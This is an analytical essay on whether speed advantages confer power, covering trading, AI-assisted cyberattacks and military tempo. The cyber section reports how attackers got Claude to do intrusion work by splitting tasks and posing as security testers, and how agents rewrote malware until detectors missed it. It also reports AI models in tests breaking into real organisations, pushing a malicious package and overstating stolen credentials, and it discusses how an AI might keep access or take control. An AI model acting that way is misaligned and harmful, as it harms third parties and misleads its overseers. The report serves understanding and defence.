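A speed bump is a smaller change, in which the exchange delays some messages but not others. Delaying every message equally would leave them in the same order. The American exchange IEX holds up incoming orders for 350 microseconds by sending them through a long coil of cable, but its own computer updates the prices of certain waiting orders without the delay. By the time a fast trader's order arrives, the out-of-date price is gone. Other designs delay attempts to trade but not cancellations, which gives market makers a head start.

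These remedies work in principle, but exchanges have been slow to adopt them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved IEX as an exchange in 2016, but IEX has remained small. In 2020 the SEC rejected a plan by another exchange, Cboe EDGA, to delay only the orders that trade against existing offers. Taiwan's stock exchange, which had matched orders in batches for years, switched to continuous trading in 2020.

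A rule change could remove the advantage of speed, but the firms and exchanges that profit from it have the money and the motive to resist such a change. Aquilina and colleagues point out that the few firms earning billions from speed have a strong incentive to keep the present system. Exchanges also make money by selling fast connections and data.

### Two failures at machine speed

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. According to a joint report by the SEC and the American futures regulator, an investment fund had started a program to sell 75,000 contracts on a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to keep its sales at 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price.

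High-frequency firms bought many of the contracts at first, then began selling them, largely to one another. This raised trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. As the price fell, the high-frequency firms passed the same contracts around, at one point trading more than 27,000 in 14 seconds while increasing their combined holdings by only about 200.

The Dow Jones index of large American companies fell to about 9% below the previous day's close. Some shares traded for a penny, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at absurd prices. The index contracts stopped falling after the futures exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return.

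The trouble came from how quickly the fund's program and the high-frequency firms reacted to one another, and it didn't require any program to malfunction. The fund's program followed its instructions, and the firms limited their own risk as they normally would.

The second failure, at Knight Capital on 1 August 2012, was much simpler. A technician updating the software on eight servers at Knight, one of the largest American trading firms, had missed one. That server still held a function Knight had stopped using years before, and a setting in the new software switched it on. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, the server didn't register when customers' orders had been filled, so it kept sending out more orders. It turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades.

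Knight's staff took about 45 minutes to stop it. They made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent 97 automatic emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them.

Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. By Aquilina and colleagues' estimate, a firm that won every latency race in Britain would need about five years to earn that much. Investors rescued Knight within days, and it merged with a competitor the following year.

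Knight's machines could act thousands of times faster than its staff could work out what was wrong, so one missed server was enough to end the company's independence. A slower firm could have made the same mistake and noticed it after a few hundred bad trades.

### Record revenues in 2026

Market activity has kept growing. *U.S. Exchanges Handle Record Volumes* (Basar, 2026) reports that the New York Stock Exchange processed more than a trillion messages in one day for the third time in its history.

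The leading trading firms have had a very strong year. Jane Street made a record $16.1 billion in net trading revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *美量化巨头被曝，单月巨亏150亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report. *Traders who got $2m in 2025 are doing even better in 2026* (Davies, 2026) reports that Hudson River Trading's revenue rose 74% in the first nine months of the year. By late November, Citadel Securities had already matched its record revenue for all of 2025.

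Most of this money must come from kinds of trading other than races for out-of-date prices. In a single quarter, Jane Street earned about three times the $5 billion that Aquilina and colleagues estimated for a whole year of latency arbitrage in all the world's stock markets. Their estimate starts from 2015 data and covers only shares, but the gap is very large. Speed may still be necessary in these other kinds of trading, but it isn't enough.

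Regulators have scrutinized those other kinds of trading. In July 2025 India's securities regulator barred Jane Street from its markets and ordered it to hand over about $570 million. The regulator alleged that the firm had bought large amounts of bank shares in the morning to push up an index, while making bigger bets that the index would fall, and had sold the shares later in the day. Jane Street denied manipulating the market and appealed. The regulator let it return later that month, after the firm deposited the money.

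The alleged scheme depended on the size and timing of trades rather than on microsecond speed, so the case is weak evidence about the rewards of speed. But it does show that a regulator far slower than Jane Street's computers could still shut the firm out of a country's markets with one order.

### From speed to prediction

In *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked*, McMurray describes a change in how trading firms compete. They used to focus on specialised chips that cut latency. Now they also compete for the computing power to train machine-learning models that they use to look for patterns in prices and in unusual data such as satellite images. McMurray was writing for a careers website, so the article is better evidence of what firms are buying than of what makes them money.

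Results in 2026 don't show a simple move from speed to prediction either. Davies notes that quant funds, which use mathematical models to pick investments, had a miserable year while the big market makers thrived. Prices moved up and down a lot without going far in either direction. That suits market makers, which end up buying during the dips and selling during the rallies. So market conditions explain a good deal of their record revenue, and their methods may have improved less than that revenue suggests.

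Many of these firms' predictions are also short-term, and improving them is a matter of better tactics rather than better strategy. When a model forecasts a price a minute ahead, the firm can check the forecast a minute later, and it can test the model thousands of times a day.

Jane Street has gone further and made bets that last much longer. In July 2026 it lost about $15 billion, its first losing month in around ten years. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 reports in *“AI股神”爆仓拖累，Jane Street7月巨亏150亿，十年来首次单月亏损！* that part of the loss came from the firm's stake in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that had borrowed money to bet on AI companies. Jane Street also lost money on Asian shares unrelated to AI. In an internal memo, it said the losses came largely from the same group of trades that had done very well the previous quarter.

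Mistakes in thousands of quick trades mostly cancel out, but Jane Street's long bets lost money at the same time. The loss was about three times the estimated yearly profit from latency arbitrage in the world's stock markets. 中财网's *Jane Street七月巨亏150亿 暴露对冲基金风险* (2026) contrasts the firm with Citadel Securities, which limited its exposure to big price swings by staying closer to ordinary market making.

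One bad month doesn't prove that Jane Street is poor at long-term investing. Even after the loss, it had more than $40 billion in net trading revenue, though reports differ on whether this covers 2026 up to mid-August or the previous twelve months. Its stake in Situational Awareness was still profitable overall. But a decade of almost unbroken success at fast trading hadn't made its slower bets equally safe. The firm also still depended on borrowing. 凤凰网 reports that it was negotiating to borrow $11 billion when the loss happened and had to tell its prospective lenders about it.

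## What has automation changed in cyber operations?

An attacker who breaks into one network often finds passwords that open others, so one break-in can lead directly to another, whereas winning one latency race does little to help a trading firm win the next.

Since 2025, AI has made break-ins faster and let attackers try more of them at once. However, attackers have mostly used methods defenders already knew, and people have chosen nearly all the targets.

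### How an intrusion unfolds

In a typical intrusion, the attacker chooses a target, studies its systems from outside, and gets in through a software flaw or a stolen password. The attacker then looks for more passwords to spread from the first machine to more valuable ones, a step called lateral movement. Finally, the attacker copies, locks or destroys data, and may leave a hidden way back in.

Speed helps most in the middle of this process, which consists of many small steps with quick feedback, such as testing whether a stolen password works. Speed also gives defenders less time to notice an intruder and cut off the first machine before others are affected. It helps much less with deciding which ministry's email is worth reading, or how much a company would pay to get its data back. Those decisions require judgement about people, and a mistake may not become obvious for weeks.

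Working in parallel helps many attackers because they need only some of their attempts to succeed. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of getting into any one organisation. If the attacker tries 30 organisations and the attempts are independent, the chance of getting into at least one is about 96%. This greatly helps a thief who would accept any of the 30, but a spy who needs one particular ministry gains nothing from attacking the other 29 unless one of them offers a way into the ministry.

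### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that a group was using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

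The human operators chose the targets and built a system that divided each attack into small technical tasks for many copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and tried stolen passwords. It also sorted stolen data by its value to a spy. It worked on several targets at once and could resume an operation days later from where it had stopped.

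Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign, for example to decide whether to move from studying a target to attacking it. Their reviews were short compared with the work they were reviewing:

| Part of the operation | Claude's work | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
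| Extracting and sorting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

At this pace, human approval hardly slowed the attack. It would matter more if the AI became much faster, as Amdahl's law implies. If Claude worked ten times faster, its one to four hours would shrink to between 6 and 24 minutes, and a ten-minute review would take up a large part of the total. The figures seem to leave out any time that finished work spent waiting for review.

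The group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary tools, such as network scanners and password crackers that anyone can download. It wrote its own code mainly to connect these tools to Claude.

This is the clearest real case of strong execution under human strategy. People chose the aims and made the main decisions, and Claude did most of the rest, whereas AlphaStar both chose its plans and carried them out. The group also used no new weapon, which makes the case easier to interpret. Anthropic could see the group's requests to Claude, while investigators usually have to work out an attacker's methods from the traces left behind.

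The effect of the extra speed is less clear. Anthropic doesn't estimate how many of the 30 targets a human team would have broken into, so Claude may have increased the amount of work done without raising the success rate. Claude also frequently overstated its findings. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results carefully.

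The campaign's persistence eventually led to its detection. Over the following ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts it identified. An attacker running its own AI model would not have faced such bans.

### Old methods at higher speed

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations from December 2025 to August 2026, reports that this approach had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. People still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

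One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, used AI agents to check whether security products could detect its malicious programs. If a product could, the agents rewrote the program and tested it again until no product detected it. In the past, a new detection method forced attackers to spend time building new tools. An attacker who can rebuild tools automatically may now recover faster than defenders can produce the next detection method, though Anthropic qualifies this with "at least in theory".

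Some criminals also expanded their access very quickly. One intruder used a single stolen developer credential to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another broke into a software provider and used its systems to take data from roughly 200 of its customers. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so the cases don't show what a typical attack looks like.

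Microsoft, which sees a much wider range of attacks, found a similar pattern. Its *Digital Defense Report 2026* found that AI had cut the time attackers need to find passwords, spread through a network and steal data from days to minutes (reported in Coker, 2026, *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*). Attacks had also grown in scale, but Microsoft's researchers wrote that none of this represented "new attack methods".

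Average breakout time, which the security firm CrowdStrike uses to mean the time from first access to spread, has fallen steadily. Palmer (2026), in *How Faster Cyber-Attacks Are Reshaping Cybersecurity Strategy*, gives the company's averages:

| Year | Average breakout time |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 84 minutes |
| 2023 | 62 minutes |
| 2024 | 48 minutes |
| 2025 | 29 minutes |

AI can't explain all of this. Before attackers had capable agents, the time was already falling by about a quarter each year, although it fell by 40% in 2025. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers also points out that attackers increasingly log in with stolen passwords, which gives them an employee's access straight away.

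Unit 42, the threat research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tracked campaigns in which AI agents carried out intrusions with standard tools (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026, *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*). In one campaign, according to *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026), the agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity, or one every 10.5 seconds. The median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds when a human was in control.

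These figures suggest that the agent was only two or three times as fast as a person at the keyboard, although an average and a median aren't strictly comparable. Much of the benefit of AI may come from running more operations at once and needing fewer skilled people, rather than from typing commands faster. EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) describes a separate Unit 42 investigation, which found that human operators ran 25 AI-assisted operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September 2026. They gained access or retrieved data at ten. That is a much higher success rate than in the 2025 campaign, but the groups chose different targets, so better AI may not be the reason.

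### A company breached in under ten hours

*An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil et al., 2026) describes one intrusion that Unit 42 investigated. An attacker used several AI agents at once to break into a company's network and then demanded a ransom. The agents mapped the company's internal systems, searched its code for passwords, and used what they found to gain control of its most powerful accounts. They also obtained keys to its cloud AI services.

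All of this took less than ten hours. Unit 42 estimates that skilled human teams would have needed about two weeks. By that estimate, the attack was about 34 times faster in elapsed time, or eight times faster if the human teams worked 80 hours in those two weeks. The attacker didn't need an undiscovered software flaw or exceptional skill. According to Unit 42, a person set the objectives and made the important decisions, while the agents carried out tasks, shared results and changed course when something failed.

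At least one defence worked. The agents tried to plant hidden access in the files the company used to set up its cloud systems, but rules protecting those files blocked the change. Such rules often require another employee to approve each change. An agent can't satisfy an approval rule by working faster, though it might get past one by stealing that employee's password too.

The attacker also used the stolen keys to run the company's AI services for further moves, at the company's expense. This is the most direct form of conversion, because a successful break-in supplied computing power for more of the same work. Anthropic reports another case, in which criminals used a stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks to attack other organisations. These cases involved little computing power, but the method is not inherently limited to small amounts.

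This account has some weaknesses. Unit 42 sells protection against attacks like this one, its two-week figure is an estimate, and part of what it knows about the AI came from the attacker during ransom negotiations. But its investigators also found traces of AI use in the network.

### JadePuffer's missing key

In late June 2026 an AI agent carried out most of an extortion attack on an organisation's database. The security firm Sysdig named the attacker JadePuffer and called it the first documented ransomware attack run by an AI agent. Ransomware locks a victim's data so the attacker can demand money for the key.

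The agent described in *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) worked quickly but used no new techniques in more than 600 separate pieces of code. It got in through a known flaw and then attacked a second server that still had weaknesses several years old. When it couldn't log in to an account it had created there, it found the cause and issued a working fix within 31 seconds. It then locked 1,342 configuration items and deleted the originals.

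But the agent never saved the key, so the victim couldn't have recovered the locked data even by paying. The payment address in the ransom note is a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation, and the agent may have copied it from its training data, though the address belongs to a real account that the attacker may have controlled. The agent wrote in its code that it had backed up the victim's databases before deleting them, but Clark found no evidence of a backup.

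Clark describes the operation as driven "end-to-end" by the AI, but he told CyberScoop (*Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*) that a person had chosen the victim and set up the servers behind the attack. Someone also seems to have supplied the database's administrator password, since the agent already had it when it arrived.

Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security firm Expel, thinks many reports overlook the person behind the attack, who appeared to be unskilled. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), he compares the attacker's behaviour to an amateur's. That comparison seems right. Extortion works better when victims believe that paying will recover their data, so an experienced criminal would make sure the decryption key was safe before encrypting anything.

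The lost key was partly an execution error, since a careful agent would have saved it without being told. But the operator had also launched the attack without checking that it could supply the key that victims would be paying for. This counts against the claim that strong execution can make up for worse strategy, though it is only one case. The attacker returned in July with a program built to destroy AI model files, according to *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026).

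### Attacks that nobody ordered

In 2026, AI models also broke into real organisations that no person had chosen as targets. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four incidents during security tests of Claude models. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a computer in a fictional scenario. It was told it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

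Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used passwords that one of them leaked to enter a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records.

An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped once it had identified them as real. Its stopping may have been luck, because the model usually carried on when researchers reran it from earlier points. The remaining incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, happened in January, and Anthropic didn't find it until August.

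Anthropic found no sign that the models coordinated, hid their actions or pursued goals outside the exercise. It concluded that the models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. Mythos 5, for instance, kept writing that its surroundings were simulated despite clear signs that they weren't. When researchers edited the record to make those signs clearer, it still attacked, and it stopped only when they gave it unambiguous proof.

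Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident reported by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorized actions on live systems.

These incidents are strong evidence that AI can carry out long intrusions without a person approving each step, but much weaker evidence that it can choose worthwhile targets. Opus 4.7 spent hours attacking a company that presumably didn't have the information the model was looking for. The incidents also can't show how well an AI would do if it tried to keep its access, because no model tried to gain anything beyond the exercise.

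### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

Defenders can use the same AI. Microsoft (2026) expects it to help them find weaknesses and respond to attacks faster. But Unit 42 warned in August that AI had shifted the balance of power from defenders to attackers, according to CyberScoop. Unit 42 sells security products, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the evidence on repairs partly supports it.

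Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the number recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4% while the total has more than doubled, so the number of exploited flaws has also more than doubled, from under 700 to about 1,400.

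Most of these flaws existed before anyone recorded them. Finding a flaw is the first step towards fixing it, but the later steps are slower. Somebody has to confirm the flaw and write a repair that doesn't break anything else, and then every user has to install it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports VulnCheck's count from Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. The list had 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% had a recorded fix.

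Large companies can repair flaws much faster than that. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October, as Krebs on Security reports in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Small open-source projects, which often depend on a few volunteers, can't work at that rate.

Mathematical proof could help defenders more than faster repairs would. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source libraries in a project with Theorem. Ordinary testing tries some of a program's possible inputs, while a proof covers every input within its stated limits. If a proof rules out a type of flaw, an attacker won't find one even by trying a million inputs a second. Proofs used to take a great deal of work, and verifying one operating system kernel, seL4, took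 20 person-years.

A proof about software covers only the property it states. For example, one shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Proofs also can't stop someone from logging in with a stolen password. Microsoft's security testers say most of their successes come from organisations giving accounts too much permanent access, a problem much older than AI.

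### What Slammer and NotPetya won

Automated attacks reached superhuman speed long before language models existed. In January 2003, a small self-copying program called the Slammer worm infected at least 75,000 servers. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), by David Moore and colleagues, found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. The worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, before people could organise a response. It put cash machines out of service and disrupted flights.

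As far as anyone knows, Slammer's author gained nothing from it. The worm could only copy itself, and could not steal data or receive new instructions. It produced so much traffic that it clogged the networks it needed to spread. Restarting a machine removed the worm, and installing a patch Microsoft had released six months earlier kept it out. Since the author apparently never tried to control the machines, Slammer is weak evidence about attackers who do. But it shows that an attacker can reach almost every vulnerable machine in the world without being able to use any of them afterwards.

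NotPetya was a more deliberate attack. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence released this destructive program through an update to a popular Ukrainian accounting package. It then spread automatically from machine to machine and into companies around the world. It looked like ransomware but gave victims no working way to recover their data. Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018) cites a White House estimate of $10 billion in damage. The shipping company Maersk took ten days to rebuild 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers.

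The damage was enormous, but Russia gained little lasting power from it. Ukraine's government stayed in place and kept resisting. The program also damaged Russian companies, and the United States responded with sanctions and later criminal charges against Russian officers.

The attack was so destructive that it also ensured Russia would lose valuable access. Researchers at the technology company Cisco noted in *The MeDoc Connection* (2017) that the attackers had been able to run programs of their choice at the roughly 80% of Ukrainian businesses that used the accounting package. The attackers might have learned far more by staying quiet for years, and making the program spread faster would not have made the attack a better decision.

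### Has access ever become lasting control?

Some attackers have kept access for a long time, mostly by being patient. In 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners warned that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. The group mostly used valid accounts and tools already on its victims' machines, so that its activity looked normal. An agent that sends hundreds of commands in two hours is easier to notice, and Unit 42 advises defenders to look for such bursts. But an AI could also be told to work slowly, and boredom would not make it rush.

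Even long-lasting access is far from control. The owners still have the machines, so they can disconnect them, change the passwords or rebuild them from backups, as Maersk did. An intruder in a power company's network might be able to cause a blackout when it chose, which would be a serious threat but wouldn't give it control of the company, let alone the country.

Attacking many targets in parallel improves the odds for an attacker who needs only one success, but each added target lowers the odds for an attacker who needs control over everyone. With a 90% chance against each of 30 independent targets, the chance of taking all 30 is only about 4%. A flaw that every target shares improves the odds greatly, as Slammer's spread showed, but the owners may then discover the flaw at the same time and fix it with the same repair.

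No known cyber operation has given attackers lasting control over a country, or even over most of the systems they entered. But the historical record leaves out undiscovered intrusions, and no attacker in it had thousands of capable agents that could break back in as fast as defenders removed them.

The number of systems such an attacker could access at once would depend on how quickly it broke in and how quickly defenders removed it. If it broke into ten systems a day and kept access to each for 30 days on average, it would have access to about 300 at a time. Breaking in ten times faster would raise that to 3,000, but if defenders also removed it ten times faster, the number would return to 300. According to Coker, Microsoft judged in October 2026 that attackers were getting the advantages of AI first.

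## Does a faster decision cycle win wars?

Armies also try to respond before the other side moves again. For about fifty years, some military thinkers have argued that whoever notices, decides and acts faster can keep the enemy reacting to situations that have already changed, until the enemy collapses. If this is true of whole wars as well as battles, an AI that has adequate strategy and acts very quickly would be hard to stop.

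### The four stages of the loop

John Boyd made this argument in briefings to American officers, which appeared in print long after his death as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018). His OODA loop has four stages:

1. Observe: take in what is happening, including the results of your own last action.
2. Orient: make sense of it, using training, culture, past experience and new information.
3. Decide: choose a course of action, which Boyd treated as a guess about what will work.
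4. Act: carry it out, which tests the guess and changes what both sides see next.

The stages overlap in Boyd's final version. A skilled pilot who recognises a situation can go straight from orienting to acting without weighing the options.

Suppose an army needs 12 hours to notice a change, agree on a response and get orders to its units, while its opponent makes a new move every four hours. Each order then responds to a situation three moves out of date. The army sees the order fail and sends a correction, which also arrives too late. Boyd expected a side in this position to overreact to some threats and miss others, and eventually to collapse into confusion.

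The military historian Martin van Creveld compared the slower side to a chess player who gets one move for every two of the opponent's. The comparison overstates the value of speed, because a chess move takes effect at once. If a commander takes ten minutes to decide to send a tank column to a bridge, and the column takes six hours to get there, cutting the decision to ten seconds saves less than 3% of the total time.

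### From dogfights to doctrine

Boyd concluded from the US Air Force's 1974 tests of two competing prototype fighters, the YF-16 and YF-17, that a pilot could win by switching manoeuvres faster than an opponent could follow. He then looked for the same pattern elsewhere. *Boyd's Big Ideas* (Slightly East of New, 2017) lists his main examples, including Germany's defeat of France in 1940 and the Israeli commando raid that freed hostages at Entebbe airport in 1976.

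The US Marine Corps was receptive to Boyd's ideas after Vietnam. In the foreword to Brown's *A New Conception of War* (2018), Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, recalls that American forces won every battle there and still lost the war. In the late 1980s the head of the Marine Corps, General Alfred Gray, had a captain, John Schmitt, write a new manual, *Warfighting*, that drew on Clausewitz, Sun Tzu, and Boyd. It remains the Corps' basic statement of how to fight.

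The manual's fourth chapter, *The Conduct of War*, tells Marines to set a pace at which the enemy's reactions are "increasingly late". It calls consistently faster decisions "a tremendous, often decisive advantage". Junior commanders act on their own judgement, in line with their superior's aims, because sending each question up the chain of command takes too long.

Speed in this doctrine includes much more than quick thinking. The Corps' *Being Faster* gives the example of a repair team that returns a damaged vehicle to action overnight instead of in two days.

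The manual also qualifies its claim by saying that commanders shouldn't rush when they have time to plan, and that they must first work out how they intend to win. It also says that plans will become less precise the further ahead they extend, and Barak and Edelman expected much the same.

### The Korean War evidence

Many readers found air combat in the Korean War the most persuasive evidence for the loop. The Soviet-built MiG-15 could climb and accelerate faster than the American F-86 Sabre, yet the US Air Force believed it had shot down ten MiGs for every Sabre it lost. Boyd attributed this to American pilots completing their loops first, because the Sabre's bubble canopy let them see more and its hydraulic controls let them change manoeuvres more quickly.

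Stephen Robinson, an Australian army historian, used the ten-to-one figure himself before learning that other historians had discredited it. Robinson, in *The Korean War and the OODA Loop*, collects later estimates by Kenneth Werrell, by Douglas Dildy and Warren Thompson, and by Thomas McKelvey Cleaver:

| Estimate | MiG-15s lost for each Sabre lost |
|---|---|
| US Air Force, after the war | 10 |
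| Werrell | 8.2 |
| Dildy and Thompson | 5.8 |
| Cleaver | 1.1 to 1.5 |

Dildy and Thompson also divided the MiGs by who flew them. The Sabres' kill ratio was only 1.4 to one against two elite Soviet divisions and about nine to one against everyone else. Training and experience can explain this sixfold difference, but the canopy and controls can't, because both groups of opponents flew the same type of aircraft.

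Other American wins had little to do with anyone's decision cycle. Sabre pilots often waited above enemy airfields and attacked MiGs during takeoff or landing. Some MiGs went into a spin at very high speed because of a design flaw, and the pilots chasing them were credited with the wins. The score may also be the wrong measure, since the MiGs' main task was to stop American bombers. China accepted heavy losses to give as many pilots as possible some combat experience, and within four years it built a large jet air force from a small group of trainees.

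Boyd reached Korea four months before the war ended, and he never fired his guns in combat (Hankins, 2018). When an army critic questioned the Korean data in the early 1980s, Boyd replied that the loop had come from the 1974 test flights. His reply is historically fair, but it means the theory can't rely on the Korean data for its most impressive number.

Germany's Erich Hartmann, credited with 352 victories in the Second World War, the most of any fighter pilot, is also a difficult case for the theory. Robinson, in *OODA Loop or Coffee Break*, quotes him as saying that his side did little dogfighting. Hartmann preferred to watch, attack only when he had the advantage, and leave. His record owed a lot to choosing his fights well, which a faster pilot could still fail to do.

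### Is the loop really about speed?

Other critics accept that the loop describes a dogfight but doubt that it describes a war. Two pilots can see each other, have the same goal and learn the result within minutes. A government fighting an insurgency may not know who its enemies are, and may need years to learn whether a policy has created more of them. James Johnson, a strategic studies lecturer writing for CSIS, a Washington research institute, reports the common complaint that Boyd's idea adds little at this level.

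Boyd's defenders reply that the critics are attacking a simplified version of his loop. Boyd called orientation the most important part because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. An army that misunderstands its enemy will keep making wrong decisions, however quickly it completes the loop. Grant Hammond, who edited Boyd's briefings, adds that controlling tempo includes knowing when to slow down. Johnson argues in a CSIS article that Boyd never meant the loop as a complete theory of strategic victory, and Robinson thinks it is useful despite its flaws.

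This is a good defence of Boyd, but it weakens the case for winning by speed alone. If orientation matters most, a side with a poor understanding of the war can't make up for it by acting faster.

Johnson doubts that AI could supply the missing understanding. He argues that AI works well where data are plentiful and problems repeat, as in supply or satellite navigation, and badly where data are scarce, as in nuclear crises. He also wrote that machines can't adapt to new situations as humans can. That claim looks weaker now that models have quickly learned the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. But data on nuclear crises are still scarce, since no two countries have ever used nuclear weapons against each other.

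Boyd's theory also depends on the slower side's people becoming confused and frightened. AI programs can produce this effect in games. Scharre quotes a Dota 2 player who felt "pressured at all times" by OpenAI's bots, and MaNa, after losing to AlphaStar, realised how much of his own play had relied on forcing opponents into mistakes. A machine wouldn't panic, so tempo might achieve less once both sides used machines to command their forces.

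### Quick victories in lost wars

Germany in the Second World War is the classic example of a country that fought fast and skilfully but lost. In 1940 it beat France in six weeks. German tank commanders made decisions at the front by radio, while the French commander-in-chief's headquarters had no radio. By the end of 1941 the German army had captured more than three million Soviet soldiers. The American analyst Trevor Dupuy estimated in *A Genius for War* (1977) that German ground troops inflicted casualties on British and American troops at a rate about 50% higher than they suffered them. Other historians dispute his method, but few doubt that the German army fought well.

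None of this made up for Germany's choice of enemies. By December 1941 it was at war with Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States, which together could build far more weapons and replace far more men. Their greater resources explain much of Germany's defeat, though its leaders had chosen to fight them.

An earlier German offensive shows more directly that tactical success need not bring strategic success. In March 1918, German troops broke through British lines using infiltration tactics that Boyd later admired. Their commander, Erich Ludendorff, had said before the attack that they would punch a hole and see what followed. The offensive gained more ground than almost any other on the Western Front since 1914, but it captured nothing that would have forced Britain or France to make peace, and Germany asked for an armistice that autumn.

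Allan Millett and Williamson Murray led a study of how seven countries' armed forces performed from 1914 to 1945. In *Lessons of War* (1988) they concluded that mistakes in operations and tactics "can be corrected, but political and strategic mistakes live forever". Retraining an army after a bad battle, for example, is easier than undoing an attack on the wrong neighbour. Seven countries in two connected wars are a narrow sample, and the losers' strategic mistakes are easier to see afterwards. Still, the judgement fits the earlier point that strategic choices are too rare for good and bad luck to even out.

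In Iraq, the United States had the faster decision cycle both during and after the 2003 invasion. American-led forces took Baghdad in three weeks. The occupation authorities then dissolved the Iraqi army, which left hundreds of thousands of trained men without work, and an insurgency followed.

American special forces responded by speeding up. Their commander, General Stanley McChrystal, has said his task force went from 18 raids a month in August 2004 to 300 a month two years later. After each raid, analysts searched captured phones and papers for the next target, sometimes quickly enough for another raid the same night. This is about as close as a human organisation has come to the machine-speed decision cycle expected of AI.

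A nearly seventeenfold rise in the tempo of raids didn't bring violence under control by itself. Violence kept rising through 2006 and fell sharply only in 2007. In *Testing the Surge* (2012), Stephen Biddle, Jeffrey Friedman and Jacob Shapiro compared local records of violence with 70 interviews of coalition officers. They found that the fall depended on both the arrival of more American troops and the decision of Sunni fighters, who needed those troops' protection, to change sides. The raids may have weakened the insurgents enough to help, but it took an agreement with former enemies to bring violence down. The US Army's history of the war, published in 2019, concluded that "an emboldened and expansionist Iran appears to be the only victor".

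### How an army uses its forces

In *Military Power* (2004), Biddle argued that how a force is used matters more in battle than better equipment or larger numbers. Since 1918, successful armies have used what he calls the modern system, in which they spread out, use cover, keep reserves well behind the front and combine different weapons so that each protects the others.

One of his cases is Operation Goodwood in July 1944. The British attacked in Normandy with more than a thousand tanks, after some 2,000 bombers had struck the German positions. They gained only a few miles, because the Germans were defending in depth and still had reserves to bring up.

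The American victory in the 1991 Gulf War seems to have depended partly on Iraqi mistakes, as well as on speed and technology. At the battle of 73 Easting, one American cavalry troop destroyed 28 Iraqi tanks in 23 minutes without losing a vehicle. Biddle noticed that the Iraqis had posted no lookouts far enough ahead to warn them and had piled sand in front of their tanks instead of digging them in. The sand marked the tanks' positions but didn't stop American shells. In military simulations that corrected these mistakes, American losses rose steeply.

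A large execution advantage won the battle, and the victory was so complete because the other side was badly exposed. An AI's speed and accuracy would probably produce similar results against a careless opponent, but much smaller gains against an army that dispersed and hid. Simulation results depend on their assumptions, but Goodwood supports the same conclusion.

### Wars that ended quickly

Speed alone has nearly decided a few wars. On the morning of 5 June 1967, the Israeli air force destroyed most of Egypt's aircraft on the ground. Israeli ground crews could refuel and rearm a jet in about ten minutes, so each aircraft flew several missions that day, while those of Israel's opponents flew one or two. This let a small air force fly as many missions as one several times its size, and Israel won the war in six days.

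In this case an execution advantage did decide a war, but the victory also relied on surprise and on a plan the Israelis had rehearsed for years. The result was less final than it looked, since Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Israel later gave back the Sinai Peninsula in return for peace with Egypt.

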